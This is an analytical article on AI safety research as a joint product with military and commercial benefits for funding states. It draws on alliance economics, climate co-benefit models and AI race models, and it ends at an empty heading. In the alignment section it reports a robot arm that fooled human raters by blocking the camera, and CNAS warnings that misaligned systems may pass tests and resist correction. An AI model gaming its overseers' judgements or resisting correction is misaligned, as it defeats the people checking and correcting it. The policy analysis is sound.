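# AI Safety Research as a Joint Product with Military Reliability and Economic Advantage

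## What it means for safety research to be a joint product

AI safety research is work on making artificial intelligence systems reliable, understandable and controllable. Many of the people who do it want to lower the risk of a worldwide catastrophe, such as one in which an AI system escapes human control. The same work may also bring more immediate benefits to a country that funds it, including dependable weapons, trustworthy public services and better products. The United States government now justifies some of this research on those grounds. People who study AI policy disagree about whether these national gains are large enough to cover the cost of the research, and about how they affect its content.

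A tool that traces a model's error back to its cause inside the model would be clearly useful to a military commander. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers and co-authors from the Center for a New American Security, describes failures of the Patriot air-defence system. In 1991 a fault in one battery's timing software let a Scud missile through, and 28 American soldiers died. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Engineers can look for such faults in conventional software because it follows explicit rules. The neural networks behind today's leading AI models learn their behaviour from data and store it in as many as trillions of numbers, so nobody can find out why a model chose the wrong target by reading the code. The tool would restore some of the engineers' ability to find the cause.

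A bank that screened loan applications with a neural network would face a lower-stakes version of the same problem. If the model rejected a good customer, the bank would want to know whether the model had misread the income figures or relied on a pattern that the law forbids using. A researcher worried about losing control of AI would use the same tool to try to learn whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because it had learned a goal nobody intended.

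### The terms

A *joint product* arises when one activity yields two or more outputs together, as raising sheep yields wool and meat. Safety research yields a lower risk for the whole world and gains for the country that pays for it. The lower risk is a *public good*, meaning that its provider cannot keep anyone from enjoying it and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Free riding* means enjoying such a good while letting others pay for it. A *spillover* is a benefit that reaches people who did not pay for the research, and a *private benefit* is one that only the funder gains. Since the funder is usually a state, "private" here means private to one country, so a better missile-defence system counts as a private benefit even though it protects millions of citizens.

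The technical terms blur together in ordinary speech. An imagined air-defence system helps to keep them apart.

| Term | Meaning | In the air-defence system |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How consistently a system does what its operator intends, under the conditions of use | It tells friendly aircraft from missiles day after day |
| Robustness | How well a system keeps working under unfamiliar inputs or deliberate attack | It still does so when an enemy feeds it false radar signals |
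| Interpretability | Research that explains a model's behaviour, often from its internal workings | Engineers find what led it to mistake an aircraft for a missile |
| Controllability | The degree to which the people in charge can direct, correct and stop a system | The crew can make it hold fire, or switch it off |
| Alignment | Making a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend | It aims to stop missiles, and not merely to score well in exercises |
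| Superhuman alignment | Alignment of systems whose work people can no longer check unaided | It plans a whole campaign that no officer could verify |

Alignment and reliability are the pair that people most often confuse. CNAS describes a robot arm trained to grasp objects based on the approval of people watching through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it looked like it was grasping it. More training and capability would make a clumsy arm better at grasping, but might make an arm with the wrong goal better at fooling the people watching. The example also suggests why aligning superhuman systems is hard, because the method depended on people being able to judge the result, and they failed even on a task that was easy to check with a closer look.

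### Why a worldwide benefit goes short of money

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., March 2025) asks whether the economics of public goods fits AI safety. It argues that markets supply too little safety because a firm that makes its models safer bears the cost but cannot capture most of the benefit. States are also tempted to underinvest, since each can wait for others to do the research. A government may also hold back for fear that a rival will spend its own money on offensive AI or economic advantage instead.

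A private benefit can reduce free riding without eliminating it. Suppose a research project costs 10 and lowers risk by an amount worth 3 to each of ten countries. The total benefit is 30, but no single country will spend 10 to get 3. Now suppose the project also gives whichever country funds it better weapons or products worth 8. That country gets 11 for 10, so it will fund the project alone if it expects nobody else to. But it would still rather have another country pay, because getting 3 for nothing beats a net gain of 1. That preference disappears only if the private benefit is worth more than the full cost of 10. Economists have worked out this logic in formal models.

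A country might also fund the project alone, without any private benefit, if lower risk were worth 12 to it instead of 3. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors in this position and suggest that great powers may be among them. They warn that powers acting alone may also speed up a race with one another, undoing part of the good they provide.

How well unilateral funding can work depends on the type of safety. Where safety is only as good as the weakest link, as in disease control, one country cannot supply it for the rest. Blomquist and colleagues put basic safety capabilities and monitoring in this category, since unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Other problems need a single breakthrough that everyone can then use, and their examples are formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification)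 and robustness techniques. Research mostly falls into this second category, which is why the joint-product idea fits research far better than it fits, for example, worldwide inspection. Research uses scarce people, computers and money, but the knowledge it produces tends to spread, at least while researchers publish.

All of this is theory, with analogies to climate policy and vaccines. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) guessed that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment. He started from another analyst's estimate of $176 million for philanthropy, industry and academia, added $100 million for government safety institutes, and left a wide margin. The total is about 0.3% of the venture capital that went into AI start-ups in 2024. He estimated that eleven governments with safety institutes could raise it almost tenfold by adding 1% of their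 research budgets. The figure is a rough one from early 2025, and a small total does not prove that free riding is the cause. The field is young, and Fox partly blames public inattention for weak safety policy.

### The claim that safety research pays its funder

The White House set out the official American version of the claim in July 2025, in America's AI Action Plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces from the official text. In a passage on interpretability, control and robustness, the plan argues that engineers know in general how large language models work but often cannot explain a particular output. This makes any given system hard to predict, and therefore hard to use "in defense, national security, or other applications where lives are at stake". The plan expects research breakthroughs to let the United States get more out of AI in such fields. The passage justifies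 the research entirely by what the country could then do with AI, and does not mention worldwide catastrophe.

The plan recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for high-risk research, lead a programme on these problems, and that the next national research strategy give them priority. It also recommends that several departments run a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency and security flaws, among other things. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, pointed out that the plan recommends actions without ordering them.

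Judd Rosenblatt, the chief executive of AE Studio, which does its own alignment research, had made a broader argument that February in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025). He thinks the *alignment tax*, meaning the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system aligned, is often negative, although policymakers think of such a tax when they hear "safety". His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It began as an alignment technique, and the leading companies adopted it because they needed it to compete. He also lists ten papers in which methods akin to alignment improved performance. Where a method does impose a tax at first, he expects investment to reduce it, just as investment lowered the price of precision-guided weapons. He therefore wants the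 government to back neglected alignment research in the style of DARPA, and to offer grants, computing credits or preferential contracts to firms that adopt the best methods.

Fox also appeals to the national interest, but he wants governments to pay because each country would itself suffer from an AI-enabled attack on its infrastructure or from a system out of control. Avoiding that harm is a country's own share of the public good. Rosenblatt describes an additional private benefit, better systems for whoever does the work, which would exist even if the danger did not. A finance ministry that doubts the danger could therefore accept Rosenblatt's argument but would have little reason to accept Fox's.

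### Four answers

On the most hopeful view, safety research that would otherwise lack funding gets it because the research also benefits the nation. The best reason to believe this is that it requires only a government that wants its systems to work, without a treaty, trust in rivals or concern for foreigners. The motive also survives a hostile political climate. The AI Action Plan never uses the phrase "AI safety", as lawyers at Steptoe noted in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, but it has sections on interpretability, control and the evaluation of models. LawAI, an institute concerned with the security of the most advanced AI, judged that each of the plan's three recommended actions on interpretability would probably help with that security. Officials had already heard the practical argument in 2021, when a national commission warned that AI systems with a reputation for unreliability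 would "stall out" because leaders would not adopt them and Congress would not fund them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites this warning.

Others accept that the money will come but expect it to fund the wrong research. A defence ministry will pay to fix problems in the system it wants to field next year, and misalignment in far more capable systems may look quite different. CNAS warns that a misaligned system can pass every test because its wrong goal happens to produce the right behaviour under test conditions, and that it may work against attempts to correct it. Additional ordinary testing for dependability could miss such a system. AE Studio, which supports the joint-product claim, concedes part of this in *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, a parallel version of Rosenblatt's essay, where it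 says that methods of this kind are "highly unlikely to be sufficient" for superintelligent systems. One of Rosenblatt's proposals would reserve computing power on federal land for "capability-friendly" alignment research, which excludes work that makes systems safer without making them more capable. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the DARPA programme and asked that it take on topics that industry neglects, such as the interaction of many AI agents. They also objected that the plan's focus on a race with China plays down the threat that AI operating outside anyone's control poses to both countries.

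National motives might also corrupt the meaning of safety, even if the right research got some money. Blomquist and colleagues call it "safety-washing" to describe advances in capability in the language of safety. The temptation is strong because much of the work serves both safety and capability. Blomquist and colleagues list reliability improvements and technical alignment research as closely tied to capability, and shutdown mechanisms and incident-response procedures as separate from it. The overlap makes safety research attractive to a national funder, but it also makes capability work easy to mislabel as safety. A reader of the AE Studio essay asked whether the government could tell safety work from relabelled capability work if it started paying subsidies, and nobody has an easy answer. Definitions can also narrow without any dishonesty. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026),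 a hearing briefing by House Science Committee staff, describes robustness as withstanding attacks "from adversaries such as China", which leaves out unfamiliar situations that involve no adversary.

The remaining answer is that firms would pay for this research anyway, which turns Rosenblatt's evidence against his conclusion. If competition forced every leading company to adopt reinforcement learning from human feedback, it needed no government subsidy, and public money for the next such method may only replace money that a company would have spent. This objection grows stronger the more alignment improves products. CNAS grants that developers have commercial reasons to work on alignment but still expects them to spend too little, because companies competing for market share find it hard to divert talent and computing power to future problems. Outsiders also have great difficulty judging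 whether a developer has done enough. *Racing to Safety*, by the legal scholars Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes a middle course, a tax credit that would make safety research profitable for firms without making capability research unprofitable.

### Military gains and commercial gains

The four answers all treat national gains as one thing, but the White House's AI Action Plan separates defence from business. Its passage on interpretability, control and robustness is about defence and other life-and-death uses. In another part of the plan, the White House attributes slow business adoption in fields such as healthcare partly to distrust and poor understanding of the technology, and recommends supervised trials, national standards and measurements of productivity. Those remedies would help a hospital decide whether to buy a system, but they need not reveal anything about how the system works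 inside.

The two kinds of buyer may also want different behaviour from the same model. Commercial developers have mostly trained their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. CNAS points out that an armed force needs a system that withholds information from people without clearance, deceives an enemy when its commanders authorise it, and supports the discriminate use of force, but doesn't do these things where nobody has authorised them. War also puts models in unfamiliar situations, and opponents try to create more of them. Research on how a model follows a chain of authority, or withstands attempts to deceive it, is therefore worth more to a defence ministry than to a company selling a writing assistant. The company would probably benefit more from cheaper ways to reduce everyday mistakes.

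Who benefits from safety research affects who has to pay for it. Firms can charge customers for a product that makes fewer errors, so the objection that they would fund the research anyway is strongest for research with commercial benefits. It is much weaker for research whose main customer is the state. Neither firms nor states have an obvious reason today to fund methods that matter only once people can no longer check a system's work, though that could change. CNAS expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military use of AI, and an armed force that wanted AI systems to run long operations unsupervised would need some grounds for trusting them.

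## Economic models of when private benefits make a country pay

A military that wants trustworthy AI helps other countries only if its government funds safety research that would not otherwise have happened. Economists have studied the same problem in military alliances. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) assumes that nations act in their own interest and that their joint undertakings are at least partly public goods. It concludes that an alliance will spend too little in total and that its larger members will pay more than their proportional share, and it supports both conclusions with figures from NATO and the United Nations.

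Both conclusions follow from a small example with invented numbers. Suppose a large country values total defence spending of D at 8√D and its small ally values it at 4√D. The square roots mean that each extra unit of spending adds less protection than the last. The large country spends 16, the point at which another unit is worth exactly the 1 it costs. The small country would spend only 4 on its own, so with 16 already provided it spends nothing. Together they value defence at 12√D, so the best total for the pair is 36. The alliance gets only 16, and the large country pays for all of it while receiving two thirds of the benefit.

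One country's safety research can benefit another even if the two have no treaty and are not friends. Olson and Zeckhauser (1967), in *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency*, pointed out that whenever two nations have a common enemy, either one helps the other by weakening that enemy. If an out-of-control AI system would endanger both the United States and China, each has a reason to let the other do the research.

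### One purchase with two outputs

Olson and Zeckhauser's argument is at its strongest when defence is a pure public good, with nothing in it for the buyer alone. But a tank brigade that protects an alliance also protects the country that owns it, and the owner can withdraw it for purposes of its own. Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, worked out what changes when a single purchase yields both kinds of benefit. They describe the buyer's welfare with a utility function of three things:

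u = u(c, x, Z)

Here c is ordinary consumption, x is the private output, and Z is the total amount of the public output that everyone provides. The buyer has income I and buys q units of the joint product at price p, so c + pq = I. Each unit yields β units of the private output and γ units of the public one. For AI safety, q would be research, x better weapons or products, and Z a lower risk of worldwide catastrophe.

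Taking the others' contributions as given, the buyer does best by choosing q so that

p = βπₓ + γπ_Z

where πₓ is the amount of consumption it would give up for one more unit of x, and π_Z is the amount it would give up for one more unit of Z. The price of the last unit of research therefore equals what that unit is worth to the buyer in private and public benefits combined. The benefit to other countries does not appear in the equation.

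Setting β to zero gives back the pure public good. In that case, if every country's research is equally productive, an extra unit of spending by an ally leads the country to spend one unit less, apart from any effect of feeling richer. A private output weakens this response, because a country that cuts its own research loses gains that its allies' research does not replace. Cornes and Sandler give the general response of country 1 to spending by country 2 as

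dq₁/dq₂ = [γ₂(βπₓ_Z + γ₁π_ZZ) + (βπₓᵤ + γ₁π_Zᵤ) · du/dq₂] / D

The second letter in each subscript shows which variable is changing. π_ZZ is the change in the value of extra public output as Z grows, and it is zero or negative because people value additional safety less when they already have plenty. The terms ending in u measure how the country's willingness to pay rises as it becomes better off. D is a positive number that depends on how quickly the value of both outputs declines.

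The important term is πₓ_Z, the change in the value of the private output as the public output grows, because it can be positive or negative. When it is positive, the two outputs are *complements*. If it is large enough, and the research yields enough of the private output, the whole expression becomes positive and the country spends more when others do. In AI, for example, dependable medical or financial systems might be worth more to a country if research elsewhere had made a notorious accident less likely, because customers would still trust the technology. But the outputs could also be *substitutes*. Leaving aside any effect of feeling richer, the country would then cut its research when others did more, though by less than in the pure case, because research abroad gives it none of the private output.

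Cornes and Sandler also proposed measuring how far a group falls short by dividing the amount its members provide when each acts alone by the amount that would be best for all of them. They prefer the term "easy riding" to "free riding" because most members contribute something, but too little. With joint products, the ratio can rise or fall as the group grows, whereas economists had generally expected larger groups to fall further short. They also found that, even without joint products, two identical countries can settle into a stable arrangement in which one provides most of the public good and the other relies on its contribution. So a country that paid for most of the world's safety research would not necessarily have the most to gain from it.

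### Tests on NATO spending

NATO offered a test because its strategy changed the mix of outputs its members bought. In the 1960s the alliance relied on nuclear deterrence, which protects an additional member without leaving less protection for the others. But conventional forces thin out when they have to hold a longer front. Under the doctrine of flexible response, which Cornes and Sandler date to 1973, European allies had to be ready to fight a conventional war before any nuclear exchange. The doctrine made conventional and nuclear forces complements, so Cornes and Sandler expected that an ally would afterwards cut its budget by less when others raised theirs, or would even raise its own.

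They report that a study of nine allies by Murdoch and Sandler strongly supported this prediction. A later study by the same two economists found that a model with private benefits fitted ten allies' spending better than a pure public-good model did. Since Sandler co-wrote the theory and both studies, independent confirmation would be stronger evidence.

Later work is less encouraging. George and Sandler (2018), in *Demand for military spending in NATO, 1968–2015*, allowed for the possibility that nearby allies might matter more than distant ones. They found that free riding was prevalent over the whole period, and also in the years since 1991 and since 1999. George and Sandler (2024), in *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, compared types of spending from 1991 to 2022 and found that free riding was greatest for equipment, then operations and maintenance,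 then personnel. This may be because an ally's aircraft can replace a country's own more easily than an ally's soldiers can.

These findings are compatible with joint production, because a country with private benefits may still cut its spending when its allies spend more. But they are evidence against the idea that complementarity is usually strong enough to make allies' budgets rise together. The extent of free riding is also disputed. *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending* objects that the recent tests ignore how budgets depend on their own past, and that a statistically significant response does not show that free riding is substantial. *Net spills among NATO allies* cites a study by Alley (2021) of 204 alliances between 1919 and 2007 that found little evidence of free riding. Alley thought that allies might spend little because their partners were capable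 or because they saved money by specialising.

For AI safety, the NATO evidence is useful mainly as a warning against assuming that countries will respond to private benefits in a particular way. It suggests that these benefits affect how countries share a burden, but it provides no number that could be applied to research budgets. NATO members also have a common headquarters and long practice in pressing one another to pay, which governments funding AI safety mostly lack.

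### Cleaner air and climate agreements

Climate policy resembles AI safety more closely in the timing of its benefits. A country that burns less coal slows warming for everyone and also cleans its own air. According to Pittel and Rübbelke (2007), in *Climate Policy and Ancillary Benefits*, the climate benefit takes about 50 years to arrive, while the cleaner air comes almost at once and is easier to estimate. A government faces a similar contrast when it chooses between dependable software next year and a lower risk from systems that nobody has built yet.

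Economists call the local gains ancillary benefits or co-benefits, and have been estimating them since the early 1990s without much agreement. *Coalition Formation and the Ancillary Benefits of Climate Policy* (Finus and Rübbelke, 2008) cites American and European studies in which the co-benefits range from 7% of the climate benefit to almost seven times as much. Estimates of the national gains from AI safety research are unlikely to be more precise than these, which at least involve measurable pollutants such as sulphur and soot.

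Pittel and Rübbelke asked whether co-benefits make a country more likely to join an international agreement. Many economists treat climate negotiations as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by staying out whatever the others do. Pittel and Rübbelke prefer the game of chicken, because two countries that both do nothing may face a catastrophe. In this game, each country would most like the other to act, but would rather act alone than let the catastrophe happen.

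In an invented example, a country gets 0 if neither country acts, 2 if it acts alone, 5 if both act, and 8 if it stays out while the other acts. If it thinks the other will act with probability p, acting is worth 2 + 3p and staying out is worth 8p, so it should act as long as p is below 40%. If acting also brings the country cleaner air worth 1, whatever the other country does, acting is worth 3 + 3p and the limit rises to 60%. If the cleaner air were worth more than 3, the country would act even if it were sure that the other would too.

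Pittel and Rübbelke conclude that co-benefits make participation more likely, especially in developing countries, where governments may rank local pollution above climate change. In their game, a country's choice depends on the benefit its decision-makers perceive.

Finus and Rübbelke reached a mostly negative answer using a different kind of model. Many identical countries first decide whether to join a coalition. The members then choose the level of effort that is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses the level that is best for itself. A coalition is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

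In the simplest version, a country either acts or does nothing. Suppose there are ten countries, acting costs 1, and each act gives 0.2 to every country. No country acts alone, but five can break even together, since five acts give each member 5 × 0.2 = 1. If one left, the other four would stop, so the coalition holds. Now add a private benefit of 0.2 for each country that acts. An outsider would still get only 0.4 from acting, so it still does nothing. But four members can now break even, because 4 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 1, so a fifth member can leave without causing the rest to stop. The stable coalition shrinks from five to four, and the ten countries' combined net gain falls from 5 to 4.8 even though each act is more valuable. With a private benefit above 0.8, every country would act without an agreement.

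This version has a sharp threshold that real policy may lack. When Finus and Rübbelke let countries choose how much to do, at costs that rise steeply with effort, co-benefits led both members and outsiders to do more. But the stable coalition had three members with or without co-benefits, and it closed the same fraction of the gap between no cooperation and full cooperation. When each extra unit of effort also brought less benefit, no coalition larger than two was stable, and co-benefits helped only in a few cases. A country that leaves the agreement still gets cleaner air from its own efforts, so this private gain gives it no reason to stay.

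Pittel and Rübbelke's result depends on having two players and a disaster that either could help avert. Finus and Rübbelke's result seems a safer guide when there are many countries. Private benefits might therefore produce several national research programmes without bringing an international agreement any closer. The lack of an agreement matters less for research, where one country's breakthrough can serve everyone, than for limits on dangerous development that every country would have to observe.

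### Choosing between two kinds of research

In these models, each country can buy only one type of good, but a government that funds AI safety can choose between research that brings it private benefits and research that does not. The following example uses invented numbers to separate how private benefits affect total spending from how they affect which research gets funded.

Suppose one country can fund reliability research and superhuman alignment, while other countries spend nothing. Spending R on reliability research produces a global benefit of 10√R and a private benefit to the country of 6√R. Spending S on superhuman alignment produces a global benefit of 30√S and no private benefit. The country receives 20% of any global benefit.

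Reliability research is worth 2√R + 6√R = 8√R to the country, and superhuman alignment research is worth 6√S. One more unit of spending adds 4/√R of value if it goes to reliability and 3/√S if it goes to superhuman alignment. The country funds each until the added value falls to 1, the cost of a unit, so it spends 16 on reliability and 9 on superhuman alignment.

A planner who counted everybody's benefits would value reliability research at 16√R and superhuman alignment research at 30√S, and would spend 64 and 225 on them. The private benefit raises the country's own spending on reliability from 1 to 16 but leaves its spending on superhuman alignment at 9. By Cornes and Sandler's ratio, reliability research rises from 4% to 25% of the best amount for the world, while superhuman alignment stays at 4%.

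This assumes that the treasury will pay for anything worth its cost to the country. Suppose the country has a fixed safety budget of 10. Without the private benefit, it would spend 1 on reliability and 9 on superhuman alignment, as before. With the private benefit, it shifts money to reliability until the last unit is equally valuable in both uses (4/√R = 3/√S), so it spends 6.4 on reliability and 3.6 on superhuman alignment.

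The country is better off, since it gets a total value of 31.6 instead of the 26 it would have got from the old split. But the global benefit falls from 100 to about 82. The old split was the one a world planner with 10 to spend would have chosen, because a country that gets 20% of every global benefit discounts both kinds of research equally. Even a planner who counted the private benefit as part of the world's gain would change the split only to 2.2 and 7.8.

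A misallocation of this kind can occur even when total spending is right. In their 1967 paper, Olson and Zeckhauser discuss an example by the economists Buchanan and Kafoglis, in which one person's immunisation also protects a neighbour, but the neighbour's immunisation protects nobody else. Left to themselves, the two buy as many injections in total as an ideal plan would provide, but too few go to the person whose immunity protects both.

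### New money and a fixed budget

So far we have assumed that reliability research does nothing for superhuman alignment. Suppose instead that a share θ of it carries over, so that each unit spent on reliability also counts as θ units of superhuman alignment. Tests on current models give only indirect evidence about the size of θ. The results below hold the country's spending at the amounts already calculated.

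| Case | Reliability | Superhuman alignment | Total serving superhuman alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private benefit | 1 | 9 | 9 + θ |
| Private benefit, new money | 16 | 9 | 9 + 16θ |
| Private benefit, budget fixed at 10 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 + 6.4θ |

If the private benefit brings in new money, it adds 15θ units to the work that serves superhuman alignment. Any carry-over (θ) above zero is a gain, because the new money doesn't take anything away from that work. A carry-over of 10% would add 1.5 units to a base of about 9.

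With the fixed budget, 3.6 + 6.4θ exceeds 9 + θ only if the carry-over θ is greater than 1. At a carry-over of 50%, the total falls from 9.5 to 6.8. The same threshold applies with other numbers, because every unit moved out of superhuman alignment removes a full unit of work on it and returns only θ.

Most real cases probably lie between these two. Suppose the treasury raises the budget from 10 to 16 because of the private benefit, still less than the 25 the country would like to spend. The same rule gives 10.24 to reliability and 5.76 to superhuman alignment. Reliability has gained 9.24 units, of which 3.24, or about 35%, came from superhuman alignment. The private benefit then helps superhuman alignment only if the carry-over is above 35%. In general, the carry-over has to exceed the fraction of the extra reliability spending that came from superhuman alignment.

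An observer could in principle find that fraction in actual budgets by checking what a ministry cut when it started a reliability programme. The size of the new programme alone is not enough to determine it. A reliability programme can also displace other research without any budget cuts. If few researchers can do either kind of work, a generous programme may hire them away from superhuman alignment, and a growing budget will then have the same effect as a fixed one.

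### Why the marginal benefit decides

In the example, the private benefit of reliability research is worth 24 to the country when it spends 16. Spending rises because each further unit adds to that private benefit, and the total does not directly affect the country's decision.

Suppose instead that the country received a private prize of 100 for its first unit of reliability research and no private benefit from later units. The research would be far more profitable overall, but the country would still buy only one unit. Its share of the global benefit was already enough to justify the first, and the prize would not make the second any more attractive.

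When a country must buy a project whole or not at all, the next unit is the entire project. That is why the total private benefit decided whether a country would fund the project costing 10 in the introduction. For the same reason, outsiders in Finus and Rübbelke's model did not act when the private benefit was 0.2, but all of them would have acted had it been above 0.8.

A high average return on past reliability work is therefore weak evidence that a government will pay for more. If firms already fund the most profitable methods, the next public dollar may bring much smaller private gains than earlier dollars did. The country may also have a cheaper way to get the same gain. Finus and Rübbelke observe that a power station can remove sulphur from its smoke with equipment that does nothing for the climate, which reduces the local benefit attributable to climate policy. A defence ministry might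 likewise get a dependable system by restricting an AI model to simple tasks or by keeping older software. Research provides a private benefit only to the extent that it improves on the best of these alternatives.

### What the example leaves out

The assumption that other countries spend nothing leaves out one advantage of a joint product. Cornes and Sandler's equation implies that when others fund the same research, a country cuts its own spending less if the research also benefits it privately. Suppose that others spent 9 on each kind of research, that their work was a perfect replacement for the global part of the country's own, and that its total budget was not fixed. The country would cut its spending on superhuman alignment from 9 to nothing, but it would cut reliability research only from 16 to about 14.3, because nobody else's research would give it the private benefit.

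Holding the country's spending fixed also overstates the case for new money. A government that knew the carry-over was 25% would raise spending on reliability research to about 28 and cut direct spending on superhuman alignment to about 2, since the reliability programme would supply the rest. The total serving superhuman alignment would stay at 9, the same as with no private benefit. It would rise above 9 only if the carry-over were greater than about 29%, because the government would then have no direct spending left to cut. A government that treats the two as separate programmes, perhaps because different ministries run them, would not make this adjustment.

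The example also assumes that reliability research never does harm. Pittel and Rübbelke mention a counterexample from climate policy in a footnote. Some particles in polluted air cool the atmosphere, so cleaning the air may add to warming. Reliability research could do similar harm if it led people to deploy powerful systems sooner or in more dangerous roles. In that case, 10√R would overstate the global benefit, which could even be negative.

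Finally, the private benefit in the example harms nobody else. That is true of a more trustworthy tax office, but a more dependable missile is valuable to its owner partly because it puts an opponent at a disadvantage. The opponent may respond by building more weapons or by deploying its own AI systems before testing them properly.

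## Models of competition between states and between firms

A country's rivals may react to its safety research by changing how fast they build AI and how carefully they test it. The joint-production models leave this out, because in them each country responds to the others only by changing how much research it buys. Economists use race models to study how much safety competitors give up when the first to finish wins a large prize.

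### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The parameter e, called *enmity*, is 0 when a team doesn't care who wins and 1 when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

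Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

s = μ/(en)

and teams choose complete safety if this number exceeds 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk with two teams and lowers it to 60% with five.

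In this model, information increases the danger. If μ is 2 and e is 1, two teams that don't know either team's capability take no risks. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, because weak teams cut corners. If everyone's capability is public, the risk is 42%, because a leader cuts corners when a rival is close behind. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later qualified this result. It found that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk, and that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory.

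The result on the number of rivals has held up better, although Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects success to leave it worse off.

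Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards methods that leave teams little to gain from taking risks. A lower alignment tax would do this. If complete safety lowered a team's score by half a point instead of a whole one, its score would be c − s/2, which has the same effect as doubling μ. The risk in the five-team race would fall from 80% to 60%, and at a fifth of the original tax every team would choose complete safety. In this model, safety research that also improves the product therefore lowers risk, provided every team can use it. This result assumes that danger comes only from missing precautions, however powerful the system is.

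### Spending safety on performance

Robert Trager and four co-authors dropped that assumption in their safety-performance trade-off model, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* summarises. Suppose a breakthrough makes alignment cheap and every developer learns about it. Several years later, AI systems might be just as risky as before, because developers have used the breakthrough to build more powerful systems. This is *risk compensation*, in which people respond to a safer activity by taking more risk.

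The effect can occur with a single developer, though competition makes it stronger. In *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, outsiders supply an amount S of safety research and a lab then chooses a level of capability C. The probability of survival is e^(−C/S), which falls with capability and rises with safety research. The lab values a disaster at 0, surviving without AI at k, and surviving with AI at C + k. It does best by choosing C = S − k, or no AI if S is below k.

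If k is 0, doubling the safety research leads the lab to double capability, and the chance of survival stays at 37%. The following table sets k to 1 and adds a version in which the lab gains nothing from capability above 1.

| Safety research (S) | Capability, no ceiling | Survival | Capability, ceiling of 1 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1 | 78% |
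| 10 | 9 | 41% | 1 | 90% |

Since the danger depends on C/S, total risk falls only if capability grows by a smaller percentage than safety research. Without a ceiling, this lab's capability always grows by the larger percentage once it has started building AI. With a ceiling, more safety research first raises the risk and then lowers it.

Modeling Cooperation calls the ceiling a performance boundary, meaning a level beyond which more performance is too expensive to be worthwhile. Developers who care little about safety may already be at this boundary, so safety research would help most with the most reckless developers. In the trade-off model, risk compensation can cancel the benefit of a breakthrough, but Modeling Cooperation considers a rise in total risk very unlikely in practice. Such a rise would require a safety improvement that worked at every level of performance and a particular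 rule for deciding who wins.

A joint product could also raise the ceiling. In the table, increasing safety research from 2 to 4 units under a ceiling of 1 raises the chance of survival from 61% to 78%. If the same research doubled the ceiling to 2, the lab would go up to the new ceiling and the chance would stay at 61%. An armed force might do the same if a method for making autonomous weapons dependable also gave it many more uses for them. Trager and his co-authors left this possibility out of their model, though Modeling Cooperation expects it to cause some risk compensation.

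### Two states and one dangerous technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that learn about a technology over time and can eventually use it without risk. Until then, each state can wait, deploy its most powerful version, or, once it has learned enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well.

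In one example, one state is ahead, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster, and each use of the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If the most powerful version has a 22% chance, both states can hold back, and they deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. The overall risk of disaster is then about 4%. If safety research lowers the 22% to 16%, both states deploy their most powerful versions immediately, and the overall risk rises to about 17%. Even if the research lowered the 22% to 5%, the overall risk would be slightly above 5%, which is still higher than the 4% when both states held back.

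These figures assume that the states settle on the safest pattern of behaviour available, and they depend on the states switching abruptly at accident risks of roughly 17% and 20%. If losing is much worse, states are more likely to be deploying their most powerful versions already, in which case making those versions safer reduces risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results are good enough to reduce the danger substantially, or work on a weaker version that states might use instead.

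They also found that a state that is behind can be more reckless than one that has caught up, if it badly wants to avoid losing and its inferior technology has a reasonable chance of success. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support, since participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. However, the participants were playing a simplified game, and governments may behave differently.

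### Helping one competitor

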